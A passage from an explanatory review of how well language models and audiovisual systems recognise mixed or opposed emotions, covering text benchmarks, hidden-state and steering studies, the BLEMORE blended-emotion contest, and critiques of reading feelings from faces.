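For each scene, three English instructors answered a yes/no question about each of Plutchik's eight emotions for the main character, and the majority answer became the label. Of the scenes, 60.9 per cent have two or more emotions, 30.7 per cent have one and 8.3 per cent have none, with an average of 1.77 per scene. Agreement among the instructors was moderate, with a mean Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. It was lowest for trust (0.27), which is also the most common label, at 48.1 per cent of scenes.

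Very few of these combinations are joy with sadness. Kotaprolu and colleagues describe each pair with a coupling, the logarithm of the ratio between how often the pair occurs and how often it would occur by chance. The coupling for joy and sadness is −2.64, so they occur together about 0.07 times as often as they would by chance. Trust and anticipation account for 0.91 of the 1.77 labels per scene, which leaves 0.86 for the other six emotions. If joy and sadness made up all of those, each appearing in 43 per cent of scenes, they would occur together in 18.4 per cent of scenes by chance. With the coupling applied, that falls to 1.3 per cent, or 62 scenes. The true number must be lower, because the other four emotions occur too.

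Kotaprolu and colleagues tested seven open models with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. They asked about one emotion at a time, once requesting step-by-step reasoning and once requesting only the answer. The table compares the averages with the score of a program that always answers "no", which gets 6.23 of every eight answers right because only 1.77 should be "yes".

| | Single answers right | Exact match | Macro F1 |
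|---|---|---|---|
| "No" to every question | 77.9% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Seven models, reasoning first | 79.9% | 19.4% | 0.461 |
| Seven models, answer only | 80.4% | 18.4% | 0.473 |

An accuracy of 80 per cent is therefore barely better than using no system, and four of the fourteen combinations of model and prompt did worse than 77.9 per cent. Macro F1 is more informative. A program that answered "yes" to everything would score at most about 0.34, while the models scored between 0.43 and 0.51. With the correction described below, the best reached 0.54. Exact match ranged from 10 to 25 per cent across all versions. Size made little difference to macro F1 when the models reasoned first. The largest scored 0.506, and one with 9 billion parameters scored 0.500.

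The most common mistake was to miss trust. Trust applies to about 2,280 scenes, and the models missed it in between 694 and 2,020 of them. In one scene, Keisha soothes a stranger's crying baby and offers to hold it while the mother rests. Keisha's label is trust, so a model that described her as caring but found no direct sign of trust was marked wrong. Some readers would agree with the model, because the mother, who hands over her baby, is the one showing trust. The low agreement on trust suggests many of these errors are similarly debatable.

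Models most often separated anticipation from trust and joy from trust, and neither pair is opposed. A test can therefore provide almost no evidence about opposed emotions even when three-fifths of its scenes contain several emotions.

### A correction that discourages joy with sadness

After a model has answered, Kotaprolu and colleagues adjust its answers with a prior, an estimate of how common each set of emotions is before anyone reads the text. There are 256 possible sets of eight emotions, and each gets a score:

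score = Σ log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) + α (Σ θᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼ)

The sums run over the emotions in the set, and pᵢ is the model's probability that emotion i is present. The first term is the model's log-odds for each emotion, which are above 0 when pᵢ is above 0.5. θᵢ reflects how common the emotion is across the dataset, and θᵢⱼ is the coupling between each pair of emotions in the set. α sets the weight of the prior. The output is the highest-scoring set.

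At a weight of 0.5, the coupling for joy and sadness subtracts 1.32 from the score of any set that contains both. If a model gives each emotion log-odds of 1 (a probability of 0.73), then, ignoring the θᵢ terms, joy and sadness together score 1 + 1 − 1.32 = 0.68, while joy alone scores 1. The correction therefore drops one of the two emotions, even though the model rated both likely.

For the Leeds message, a model might give joy 0.9 and sadness 0.8, which are log-odds of 2.20 and 1.39.

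| Output | No prior | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy and sadness | 3.58 | 2.26 | 1.60 |
| Joy alone | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Sadness alone | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The mixture barely survives at a weight of 0.5, the best weight for two of the seven models, and disappears at 0.75, the best weight for two others. Without a prior, the weaker feeling needs a probability above 0.5 to stay in the output. With the coupling, it needs 0.79 at the lower weight and 0.88 at the higher one. The θᵢ terms usually raise this threshold further. For example, if sadness applied to a fifth of the scenes, it would need 0.88 even at the lower weight.

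The same penalty can help with ambiguous messages. For "Well, that's me off to Leeds, then", independent outputs of 0.60 for joy and 0.54 for sadness produce a false mixture, which the penalty removes. But the penalty is the same for every text, so it can't distinguish a message that could be read either way from one in which the writer mentions a slight sadness. It removes the mixture in both cases whenever the model is unsure enough.

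The coupling overturns an answer more often when the model is less confident. All seven models tended to be overconfident, with average confidence between 0.92 and 0.998. An answer at 0.97 has log-odds of about 3.5, which the coupling alone won't overturn. In the two models that benefited most, the correction fixed more than one answer per scene, on average, in the quarter of scenes where the model was least confident, and almost none where it was most confident. Models tend to be unsure about a faint second feeling, so the coupling is especially likely to overturn their answer about it.

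The correction raised average macro F1 from 0.461 to 0.475 with reasoning and from 0.473 to 0.483 without it. For the model that gained most, about two-thirds of the gain came from the θᵢ terms and a third from the couplings. Kotaprolu and colleagues don't report what happened to the scenes with opposed labels, where the correction carries the same risk as correlation losses.

When explaining the method, the paper says the prior was estimated from the training set, but when describing the experiments, it says the labels of the whole dataset were used. If they used the whole dataset, the prior contained information about the test answers. They also chose α for each model by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best F1. The prior has only 36 numbers, estimated from thousands of scenes, so any advantage from including the test labels is probably small, but most of the gains are small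 too.

Kotaprolu and colleagues interpret the couplings as reflecting Plutchik's wheel, since joy and sadness are opposites on it and have the most negative value. The next most negative pairs are anger with joy (−2.31) and fear with joy (−2.19). Those pairs aren't opposites on the wheel, where anger sits opposite fear, but each combines a pleasant feeling with an unpleasant one. The couplings therefore seem to reflect how rarely pleasant and unpleasant feelings appeared together in these scenes, and in the majority votes on them, more than they reflect the wheel. A team that used this prior on messages from people leaving home or grieving would be applying patterns from a different kind of text.

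### Guessing the writer's own word

In both of these tests, readers supplied the labels. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues used the writers' own words instead. They collected about 33,700 Reddit passages in which people wrote "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion, removed the emotion word and asked 14 language models to fill the gap. The passages average 259 words and together contain 251 different emotion words.

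Exact matching is a harsh standard because the word list includes near-synonyms such as "thankful" and "grateful". Shu and colleagues therefore also converted each word into ten yes/no values, one for each of Plutchik's eight emotions plus positive and negative. "Angry" and "furious" then count as the same answer. Among the models that follow written instructions, GPT-4o did best, giving the exact word in 31.3 per cent of gaps and matching all ten values in 38.8 per cent. Four examples from similar passages raised these figures to 36.4 and 43.6 per cent. RoBERTa, a far smaller model trained by filling gaps, matched GPT-4o on exact words without any examples.

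Most of the models did worse when asked to reason step by step. They also overused words such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "grateful" where people had written "scared", "tired" or "happy", and they often chose a milder word, such as "angry" for "furious". A system that measures distress by the strength of the words a model supplies would therefore tend to underestimate it.

Each gap has one correct word, which makes the test a poor guide to mixed feelings. One writer described how they felt after getting a role in a film, and the missing word was "afraid", because the director didn't know the writer had no acting experience. The writer may have been delighted as well, but a model that answered "excited" would be marked wrong. Some passages have several gaps, and a passage missing both "happy" and "sad" would be a useful test. But Shu and colleagues score each gap separately, so their results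 don't show how often a model gets two opposed words right in one passage.

Three emotion researchers checked whether GPT-4o's wrong answers were unreasonable. They read 213 passages for which its answer differed from the writer's on at least one of the ten values, without knowing which word was GPT-4o's and which was the writer's. The majority preferred GPT-4o's word 97 times and the writer's 89 times. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.21. A preference for GPT-4o's word doesn't make it correct, because the writer had already said how they felt. But these preferences suggest that many passages support more than one emotion, and in some the writer may have felt both and named only one.

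Another response to this problem is to stop requiring a match. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* describes a language model that reads an utterance, its dialogue and a proposed emotion, then judges whether the emotion is plausible. Its judgments agreed strongly with people's on all the benchmarks tested. This method is fairer to a system that picks a reasonable alternative, but it still assesses one label at a time. For the Leeds message, the model would accept joy from one system and sadness from another, without requiring either to return both.

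All the models in these three tests date from 2025 or earlier, and most from 2024, so their scores probably understate what current models can do. CHIARO is more recent and includes GPT-5.5, but in its scenes one person has the pleasant feeling and another has the unpleasant one. A team can't tell from these results how often the model it plans to use will find two opposed feelings in one writer, so it would need to test that itself with the opposed pairs and contrast sets from the previous section.

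### What the hidden states might add

A score can't show whether a model that answered only "joy" also detected the sadness in the text. If it did, that information might be recoverable from its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. Kotaprolu and colleagues cite two papers as evidence that language models can represent ambiguous emotional cues internally, but neither paper shows whether this holds for mixed feelings.

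Hong and colleagues presented AER-LLM in 2025. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes it as a study of recognising ambiguous emotions. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) appears to cover the same work, which it describes as a set of prompts that include the earlier dialogue, some with examples and some without. This is evidence about how to prompt a model, not about its internal states.

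The other paper, *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026), examines models' internal processing as well as their answers. The researchers asked models factual questions about passages with different emotional tones. Llama 3.1 8B answered 48 per cent correctly for neutral passages, 36 per cent for happy ones, 34 per cent for sad ones and 31 per cent for angry ones. The gaps remained after training on the task. The researchers also measured the model's attention, meaning how much weight it gives to each earlier word as it processes a new one. From those measurements alone, a simple classifier identified the passage's emotion 86 per cent of the time.

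Accuracy was lower on both happy and sad passages than on neutral ones, so it doesn't simply rise or fall with valence. But some of the gap could come from harder subject matter, because the passages were different texts. Each emotional passage had only one emotion, so the study can't show how a passage with two opposed emotions would affect attention.

#### Whether joy and sadness share one axis

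Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, give the clearest evidence that language models represent opposite emotions at opposite ends of a direction in their hidden states. For each emotion labelled in GoEmotions, they averaged a model's hidden states over the texts with that label and subtracted the average for neutral texts, which gave one vector per emotion. They then looked for the direction along which these vectors differ most. In Llama 3.1 8B, the emotions' positions along this direction correlated with their valence (how pleasant they are) at up to 0.89, and a combination of several directions reached 0.97. Joy and gratitude lay on one side, and sadness and grief on the other. Two other open models gave similar results.

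These emotion vectors thus differ mainly in valence, but they can also differ in other ways. Whether a hidden state can represent two feelings at once depends on the angle between their vectors. If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c, a hidden state that is their sum has a reading of 1 + c along each. When the vectors are perpendicular, c is 0 and both readings are 1. If joy and sadness point in exactly opposite directions, c is −1, so both readings are 0 and the state looks neutral.

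Now suppose that each vector has a valence part and a part of its own:

- joy = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- sadness = (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

Here c is −0.36, and the joy and sadness vectors add up to (0, 0.8, 0.8), where the first number is valence. The sum has a valence of 0 but scores 0.64 on both joy and sadness, so a program that checked each emotion separately would find both, while one that checked only valence would find neither.

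Sun and colleagues didn't test mixed feelings, because they kept only examples with exactly one emotion. Their count, 211,225, is the number of individual judgments in GoEmotions, according to Öhman and Mohammad, so a comment that one rater marked as joy and another as sadness may have contributed to both vectors. The judgments they left out include the roughly 5,860 in which a single rater marked both a positive and a negative emotion. Running those comments through the same models and measuring the joy and sadness readings would take little work, since the data and the method already exist.

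#### Whether both can be active together

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar, et al., 2026) comes closest to an answer. In it, a team at Anthropic extracted 171 emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they asked the model to write 1,200 short stories, averaged its hidden states over those stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in neutral text.

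The researchers then measured how active the vectors were on new messages, just before the model began its reply. Each message implied a feeling without naming it, for example by describing a dog's death or a daughter's first steps, and the expected vector was strongly active each time. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, including the ones about the dog's death and an eviction notice. So the vectors for a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion can be active at the same point in the text.

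This may not be a mixed feeling in one person, though. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that "loving" reflects the model's tendency to reply with empathy, in which case the sadness belongs to the user's situation and the love to the coming reply. Labelling the user bittersweet because a probe detected both would be the same mistake as a classifier attributing Mum's tears to the Leeds writer. The researchers also found that betrayal and similar situations activated several vectors in more complex patterns, but they designed each of the twelve messages around one main emotion.

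They also report that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at each word and don't keep a lasting record of how a particular person feels, though the model can still look back at earlier words. In the Leeds message, the "happy" vector might therefore peak at "thrilled" and the "sad" vector at "cried", with neither especially high at the end. A test for mixed feelings should take readings along the whole message, because a single reading at the last word, where Sun and colleagues took theirs, could miss one of the feelings.

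#### Whether it changes the output

Researchers test how these vectors affect a model by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector on the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The team stresses that these results do not imply that the model feels anything.

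Sun and colleagues changed the tone of generated text in the same way. Pushing along the valence axis in either direction moved the text's valence by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Pushing along the arousal axis changed behavior that has little to do with tone, such as refusals, which rose from 20 to 86 per cent on one set of requests when arousal was lowered. They attribute this to vocabulary, because words typical of refusal, such as "sorry", lie in a different region of the space from words typical of agreement, such as "sure".

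Steering with a single emotion can also make the text less coherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, three people rated text steered towards joy or anger, and they agreed completely on which texts were positive and which were negative. But the joyful texts averaged 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, and the angry ones only 2.43. Part of what the raters recognised as anger was a stream of profanity, so the result is better evidence that the steering direction represents negative feeling than that it represents anger in particular.

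These experiments push the model towards one emotion or along one axis at a time. There is some reason to expect two opposed emotions to interfere with each other. In Claude, the "sad" vector makes words such as "grief" and "tears" more likely, and makes "excited" and "excitement", which the "happy" vector promotes, less likely. If both vectors were active as the model wrote its reply to the Leeds writer, their effects on those words would partly cancel, and the reply could be flatter than either feeling warrants.

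A builder with access to an open model's hidden states can find out where the model loses a feeling. The contrast set from the previous section contains one version of the message with only the thrill and one with only the crying. If the sadness reading for the full message is close to the reading for the crying alone, but the model prints only "joy", the model loses the sadness when it produces its answer. A small classifier trained on the hidden states, or a separate yes/no question about sadness, may then recover it. If adding the thrill lowers the reading, the model has lost much of the sadness before it answers, and training on examples that contain both feelings is more likely to help.

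## Testing recognition from face, voice and video

A friend on a video call might hear a sadness in the Leeds writer's voice that the written message leaves out. Software that analyzes faces and voices could in principle do the same. The most direct evidence on whether it can comes from a dataset of actors performing two emotions at once and a 2026 contest that used the dataset.

### Actors performing two emotions

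Lachmann, Israelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not all Blends are Equal*, present BLEMORE, a set of 3,050 video clips with sound. In 1,390 of them, one of 58 actors performs anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state. In the other 1,660, an actor performs two of the five emotions together, which gives ten possible pairs. Each pair comes in three versions, with both emotions equally strong (50/50), the first stronger (70/30) or the second stronger (30/70). The numbers are only labels, and the actors didn't aim at exact proportions. A 70/30 blend of happiness and sadness means mainly happiness with a little sadness.

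The researchers gave the actors definitions and example situations for the single emotions, but let them come up with their own situations for the blends. Actors had to recall a time when they had felt the combination and, if possible, get back into that state. They could laugh, cry or groan but not speak. Each clip is labeled with the emotion or blend its actor was told to express, so the researchers didn't need to combine annotators' votes. However, the label doesn't show that anyone else can see the blend.

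Four of BLEMORE's ten emotion pairs combine happiness with a negative emotion. The other six combine two negative emotions, such as anger and disgust, so a score on these blends mostly measures how well a model recognizes blends that aren't mixed feelings.

### Presence and salience accuracy

The contest used two measures. Presence accuracy is the share of all clips for which a system names exactly the right emotion or pair. Salience accuracy is the share of blended clips for which it also gets the balance right, such as 70/30 happiness and sadness.

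| Output | Presence | Salience |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness 70, sadness 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Happiness 50, sadness 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Happiness 30, sadness 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Happiness alone | 0 | 0 |
| Happiness 70, fear 30 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures are forms of exact match, so they are stricter than the F1 scores used in most text tests. Always answering with the most common single emotion gives a presence accuracy of 0.074 on the test clips. Always answering with the most common blend gives 0.056 for presence and 0.033 for salience.

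About 46 per cent of the clips show a single emotion or none, so a system that recognised all of those but never predicted a blend would have a presence accuracy of about 0.46 and a salience accuracy of 0. A presence score below 0.46 therefore does not show that a system can recognise blends, and salience has to be read alongside it. One of Lachmann and colleagues' video models, for example, scored 0.293 for presence but only 0.054 for salience. They think it probably predicted an emotion only when the evidence was strong, which avoided false alarms but produced few blends.

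### How scores become 70/30 or 50/50

Most systems in the contest gave the six categories weights that add up to one, then converted the weights into one of the allowed answers. *Foundation Model Embeddings Meet Blended Emotions* (Chapariniya, Farhadipour and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisers' procedure, which keeps the two highest weights, drops any below a presence threshold, and returns a single state if "neutral" is still there. If two emotions remain, the procedure returns 50/50 when the difference between their weights is within a salience threshold, and 70/30 in favour of the stronger emotion when it is larger.

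*Ordering Matters* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the higher of the two emotion weights by their sum. If happiness gets 0.45 and sadness 0.25, the result is 0.45 ÷ 0.70, or 0.64. This is above the paper's cut-off of 0.61, so the answer is 70/30. The cut-off makes sense because it is close to 0.6, the midpoint between the 0.7 that a perfect output would give for a 70/30 clip and the 0.5 it would give for a 50/50 clip.

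The two methods can give different results for the same weights. The table compares Lee and colleagues' rule with the organisers' rule, using the lowest and highest salience thresholds that Chapariniya and colleagues found best for different groups of actors.

| Happiness, sadness | Share rule, cut-off 0.61 | Difference rule, threshold 0.05 | Difference rule, threshold 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.41 | 50/50 | 70/30 | 50/50 |
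| 0.45, 0.25 | 70/30 | 70/30 | 50/50 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 70/30 | 70/30 | 50/50 |
| 0.75, 0.20 | 70/30 | 70/30 | 70/30 |

In the third row, the weights are what a perfect model would output for a 70/30 clip, but a threshold of 0.43 turns them into 50/50. A threshold that high can be the best choice only if the weights carry little information about which emotion is stronger. In that case, a system does about as well by answering 50/50 nearly every time, which is right for a third of the blends.

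Chapariniya and colleagues conclude that the best salience threshold depends on the actor, because people express the same blend differently. That is plausible, but chance may also contribute. They chose each threshold using only eight or nine actors, and if several thresholds score almost equally well, the choice between them can depend on a few clips. The presence threshold varied much less, from 0.10 to 0.14. Either way, a developer who tunes the salience threshold on one group of people can't assume that it will suit another.

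### Results of the 2026 contest

Teams in the contest, which was part of the 2026 IEEE conference on face and gesture recognition (FG 2026), trained their systems on 43 actors and tested them on 594 clips of 15 others. *CANDOR* (Götzinger and Frick, 2026) describes the winning system. Lee and colleagues came second and Chapariniya and colleagues sixth. The baselines in the table are Lachmann and colleagues' own systems.

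| System | Presence | Salience | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Götzinger and Frick | 0.641 | 0.272 | 0.457 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.423 | 0.201 | 0.312 |
| Chapariniya and colleagues | 0.391 | 0.168 | 0.279 |
| Baseline with the best presence | 0.332 | 0.114 | 0.223 |
| Baseline with the best salience | 0.268 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The winner's presence score is well above the 0.46 that a perfect single-label system would get. Even if the winner recognised every single-emotion clip, it must have named both emotions correctly in at least a third of the blends. The second-placed system's 0.423 doesn't prove that it named both emotions correctly in any blend, but its salience score shows that it got both the emotions and their balance right in a fifth of them.

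Every system was worse at judging the relative strength of blended emotions (salience) than at naming them. If the winner recognised blends as often as single emotions, it got the balance right in about 42 per cent of the blends whose emotions it had named (0.272 ÷ 0.641), compared with 33 per cent for guessing among the three versions. It probably recognised blends less often, which would make the true figure higher than 42 per cent, but its ability to tell which feeling is stronger still looks modest.

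Small differences between teams' salience scores mean little. The test has only about 320 blended clips, so a score of 0.20 has a 95 per cent margin of error of at least 0.04 either way. The gap between second and sixth place falls within that margin.

#### How the winning system worked

Most teams started from encoders, models that other researchers had trained to turn video or sound into lists of numbers. Götzinger and Frick found that these numbers depend far more on who the actor is than on what the actor is expressing. To correct for this, they averaged the numbers over each actor's clips and subtracted that average from the numbers for each clip. The result mostly reflects how the clip differs from the actor's usual appearance and sound.

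Götzinger and Frick also kept the encoders separate until each had made its own prediction, then combined the predictions. Joining the encoders' numbers into one list before prediction had made each encoder less useful. The remaining two steps relied on the design of the dataset. Every actor had recorded a similar mix of emotions and blends, so they penalised the model during training for predicting a different mix. At test time, they adjusted the predictions with a further round of optimisation.

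When Götzinger and Frick combined the same kind of encoder in more conventional ways, the ensemble averaged 0.274, close to sixth place. Their four changes therefore account for most of the lead, but some of them would be hard to use outside the contest. Suppose a system first labels twelve of an actor's clips as anger and none as anger with disgust. In BLEMORE, that is almost certainly wrong, and relabeling some of the anger clips as anger with disgust will raise the score. But a caller to a complaints line may be angry in all twelve clips, so the same adjustment could introduce errors.

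Subtracting a person's average has a similar problem. It works in BLEMORE because each actor performs every emotion, so the average is close to the actor's ordinary state. If a patient has been sad in every recording, the average includes that sadness, and subtracting the average removes the feeling a clinic most needs to detect. A developer would need recordings of each person in a range of moods, which a first-time caller can't supply.

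#### What helped the other teams

Lee and colleagues used 36 encoders and trained their system to pick the 22 most informative for each clip. The system averaged 0.323 on the validation data, but only 0.224 when a plain average of all the encoders replaced this selection. The system also has two outputs per emotion, a sigmoid for whether the emotion is present and a softmax for its relative strength, which it multiplies to get its final weights. For example, if the presence outputs are 0.9 for happiness and 0.8 for sadness, and the strength outputs are 0.68 and 0.30, the products are 0.61 and 0.24. Happiness then has 72 per cent of the total, so the answer is 70/30.

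This design fits the distinction between presence and strength well, but the presence outputs may not be usable as probabilities. The loss Lee and colleagues give for them rewards high outputs for emotions in the label but doesn't penalise high outputs for emotions that aren't. They also tried binary cross-entropy, which does penalise high outputs for absent emotions, but it worked less well. A team that wanted only a list of the emotions present would have to check the presence outputs separately.

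Like many contest systems, theirs also used the unlabelled test clips. During training, they pushed the model towards features that didn't reveal whether a clip came from the training set or the test set. In an earlier version, this raised the presence score on the test clips from 0.428 to 0.450 and left the salience score about the same. A deployed system could do this only if its developers already had recordings from the people it would serve.

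Chapariniya and colleagues' most useful single encoder was Google's general-purpose Gemini Embedding 2.0, although it processed only the first two seconds of each clip. Adding it and two encoders for body movement raised the presence score from 0.357 to 0.391, while the salience score stayed at 0.168. The researchers suggest that signs of which emotion is stronger may appear later in a clip. Blended clips tend to be longer than single-emotion ones, so a system might use length as a clue that two emotions are present, which would help only in BLEMORE.

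#### Face and voice

The face and the voice were about equally informative. On the test clips, the best voice-only system among Lachmann and colleagues' baselines scored 0.311 for presence, the best video-only system scored 0.293, and the best system combining the two scored 0.332. Combining them helped more in validation, where the best combined system scored 0.345 and the best system using only one scored 0.290.

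Developers train most speech models to recognise words, but BLEMORE's actors use none. Chapariniya and colleagues trained a small classifier on the middle layers of one such model, Wav2Vec2. These layers carry information about pitch and rhythm. The classifier's average score was 0.207 in validation. Retraining the whole model, which has 95 million parameters, on fewer than 2,500 clips gave only 0.161.

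Lachmann and colleagues' baselines mostly summarise a clip with statistics such as the mean and median of each feature. These statistics don't depend on the order of the frames, so a clip of someone smiling through tears can resemble one of someone who smiles and then cries. The labels don't distinguish the two either, because the actors were free to decide how to show the blend. Results on BLEMORE therefore can't show whether a system recognises two feelings shown at once or only finds signs of each somewhere in the clip.

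### How people do on the same clips

In an earlier study, human judges watched and heard recordings of 18 of the actors. On average, they identified both emotions in 43 per cent of the blends. This isn't directly comparable with the winner's 0.641, which covers single emotions as well as blends. The winner's score on blends alone could be as low as 0.34. The judges also hadn't trained on thousands of labelled clips from the same studio, and they couldn't use the fact that every actor had recorded a similar mix.

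The human figure is more informative about the labels. If people miss at least one of the two emotions more than half the time, many clips probably don't show the intended blend clearly. Some actors may have conveyed only one emotion, or one that viewers would name differently. A system that agrees with the label on these clips has learned how these actors respond to an instruction, rather than how to recognise what a viewer would see.

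### Whether happiness with sadness is harder

Neither of the contest's measures separates blends of opposed emotions from blends of two unpleasant ones, so the rankings don't show how well systems recognize opposed emotions. About one blended clip in ten combines happiness with sadness. A system that missed all of these clips would lose only about 0.05 in presence accuracy and 0.10 in salience accuracy, and could still have come second.

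Either result is plausible. Opposed emotions can show in different parts of the face, as in the studies of people moved by poems, whose brow muscles and smiling muscles were active together. But anger and disgust both tend to lower the brows, so one can hide the other. A laugh and a sob can also sound alike, and an encoder that mainly captures how pleasant a clip seems would place a bittersweet one near neutral.

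Lachmann and colleagues plotted the features that two of their encoders produced for happy, sad and blended clips, after adjusting for each actor. They saw distinct patterns for the single emotions and the blends, which suggests that these two encoders retain some information about the mixture. The plots don't give a recognition rate.

The dataset is public, so anyone with a system's predictions can calculate the rate for each pair. The test set has only about 32 clips of happiness with sadness, so a score of 0.50 on them would have a margin of error of about 0.17. Pooling the roughly 130 clips from all four pairs that include happiness would reduce the margin to about 0.09.

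#### Compound expressions in film and television

MAFW, an older and larger dataset, uses clips from films, television and YouTube. Lachmann and colleagues report that 4,058 of the 8,996 clips in its compound-emotion task show two or three emotions. The task has a separate class for each of 11 single states and 32 combinations, and doesn't record which emotion in a combination is stronger.

Some combinations of emotions are much more common than others, which makes the overall score misleading. One recent model, AVF-MAE++, classified 43.8 per cent of clips correctly but averaged only 17.3 per cent across the 43 classes when each class counted equally. It must have done far better on the common classes than on the rare ones.

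### Ambivalence and hesitancy in answers to questions

People in ordinary videos also talk, and their words may not match their face or voice. BAH, short for Behavioural Ambivalence/Hesitancy, is a dataset of 1,427 videos in which 300 people answer questions meant to draw out ambivalence or hesitancy. Experts labelled the videos by looking for conflicting cues in the face, voice and words. For example, someone might say "Yes, I'm definitely going to give up smoking" in a flat voice while shaking their head.

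BAH is closer to real use than BLEMORE's wordless performances because people give their own answers. But it merges ambivalence and hesitancy into one yes/no label, and the two can occur separately. Suppose someone rates giving up smoking 4 out of 5 for how good it seems and 4 out of 5 for how bad it seems. They score 4 on Griffin's index of ambivalence, which is high, even if they answer fluently. Someone who rates it 0 for good and 4 for bad scores −2, but may still hesitate out of embarrassment. A system could therefore score well on BAH by detecting pauses, without learning to detect ambivalence.

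Conflicting cues aren't proof of mixed feelings either. A shop assistant who smiles but sounds irritated may feel only irritation and be hiding it. To check what the label captures, researchers could ask people to rate their positive and negative feelings separately right after each answer, then compare these ratings with the experts' judgments.

Combining channels by averaging, as Chapariniya and colleagues' system does, is also a problem for this task because it can make conflict between channels look like uncertainty within them. Suppose a person's words suggest joy at 0.8 and sadness at 0.1, while their voice suggests the reverse. The average is 0.45 for each emotion, the same as if both channels were unsure and gave 0.45 to each. A system meant to find conflicts therefore has to keep the separate outputs, or at least a measure of how far apart they are.

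### Speech with weights from listeners

EM2LDL, the multilingual speech collection described earlier, also gives each recording weights over several emotions. Each weight is that emotion's share of the listeners' ticks, while BLEMORE's weights come from the instructions to the actors.

A model trained on BLEMORE's 70/30 clips and tested on such recordings would therefore face two changes at once. The recordings contain words, in up to three languages, and the weights mean something different. It would be unclear which change caused a low score, and a high score would be hard to interpret. Developers who want to combine such datasets would do better to match them by which emotions are present and treat the weights separately.

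### Signals from the brain and body

A few groups try to recognise mixed feelings from physiological signals, which people can't easily fake. Lachmann and colleagues describe MD-MER, a dataset of brain activity measured through the scalp (EEG), skin conductance, pulse and face video from 73 people who watched film clips. The recordings cover positive, negative, mixed and baseline states, with only one mixed recording per person.

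If viewers' feelings are labelled as mixed because of the film they watched, some of those labels are probably wrong. Even after *Life Is Beautiful*, fewer than half of the viewers reported being both happy and sad. DMER, the dataset with brain signals described earlier, avoids this problem by using the viewers' own ratings as labels. However, each rating covers a whole clip, so it doesn't show when the feelings overlapped.

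Brain data may also vary too much between people for one pattern to stand for an emotion. *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from a study that had linked 34 emotion categories to individual brain patterns. The original study had looked for one pattern per category. The reanalysis made fewer assumptions about how the data would vary. It did not find the original links, and it found large differences between individuals. This doesn't rule out such patterns, because the result comes from one dataset and an analysis that allows for variation may be more likely to find it. But a pattern found under one set of assumptions needs testing under another before it is used in a product.

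### What expressions can show about feelings

In 2005, software rated the face in the *Mona Lisa* as 83 per cent happy, 9 per cent disgusted, 6 per cent fearful and 2 per cent angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). The software divided its total among a fixed list of emotions and would have done so for any face, so the scores alone don't show that the expression was mixed. Under BLEMORE's rules for converting weights, they would still count as a blend if the presence threshold were low enough.

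In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and colleagues reviewed machine-learning studies from two opposing schools. One holds that emotions are built into the brain and have the same facial expressions in every culture. The other, which Barrett helped to found, holds that the brain constructs each emotion and its expression from context and past experience. InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, reports their conclusion that the models only reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers had built into them, so machine learning had not settled the dispute.

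Barrett is a party to that dispute, but the criticism applies to studies from both schools, and BLEMORE shows how the problem can arise. It uses five emotions, allows at most two at a time, and excludes neutral from blends, so a model trained on its clips can only give answers of that form. If an actor recalling a farewell also showed relief, the model couldn't report it, and a high score wouldn't show that feelings come in such pairs. BLEMORE is still useful for measuring whether a model recovers what actors intended to convey, but it doesn't measure what they felt.

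People outside a studio also express emotions less consistently than a fixed set of expressions implies. In the Western studies that Barrett and colleagues cite, people scowled in only about 35 per cent of cases of anger. If each of two feelings showed in a typical way 35 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would be visible only about 12 per cent of the time (0.35 × 0.35). Real expressions aren't independent, so this is a rough illustration of why a system that looks for two typical expressions at once could miss most cases of mixed feelings.

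Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* describes an earlier study of famous actors' poses. The actors portrayed the same emotion with a variety of facial movements, and similar poses didn't reliably express the same emotion. BLEMORE's organisers told their actors to avoid overtly stereotypical expressions, which should make the clips more realistic, but they acknowledge small, systematic differences between acted and spontaneous expressions. Their actors came from a European setting, and the clips don't show a surrounding situation that could help a viewer choose between two readings.

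Mistaken readings of this kind can do serious harm even without software. A Texas court sentenced Melissa Lucio to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze indicated guilt. An opinion by Barrett and colleagues that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from facial expressions helped to stop her execution in 2022. In 2026 an appeals court declined to overturn the conviction. A program trained on labels from people who read faces as the Ranger did would learn to make the same inference.

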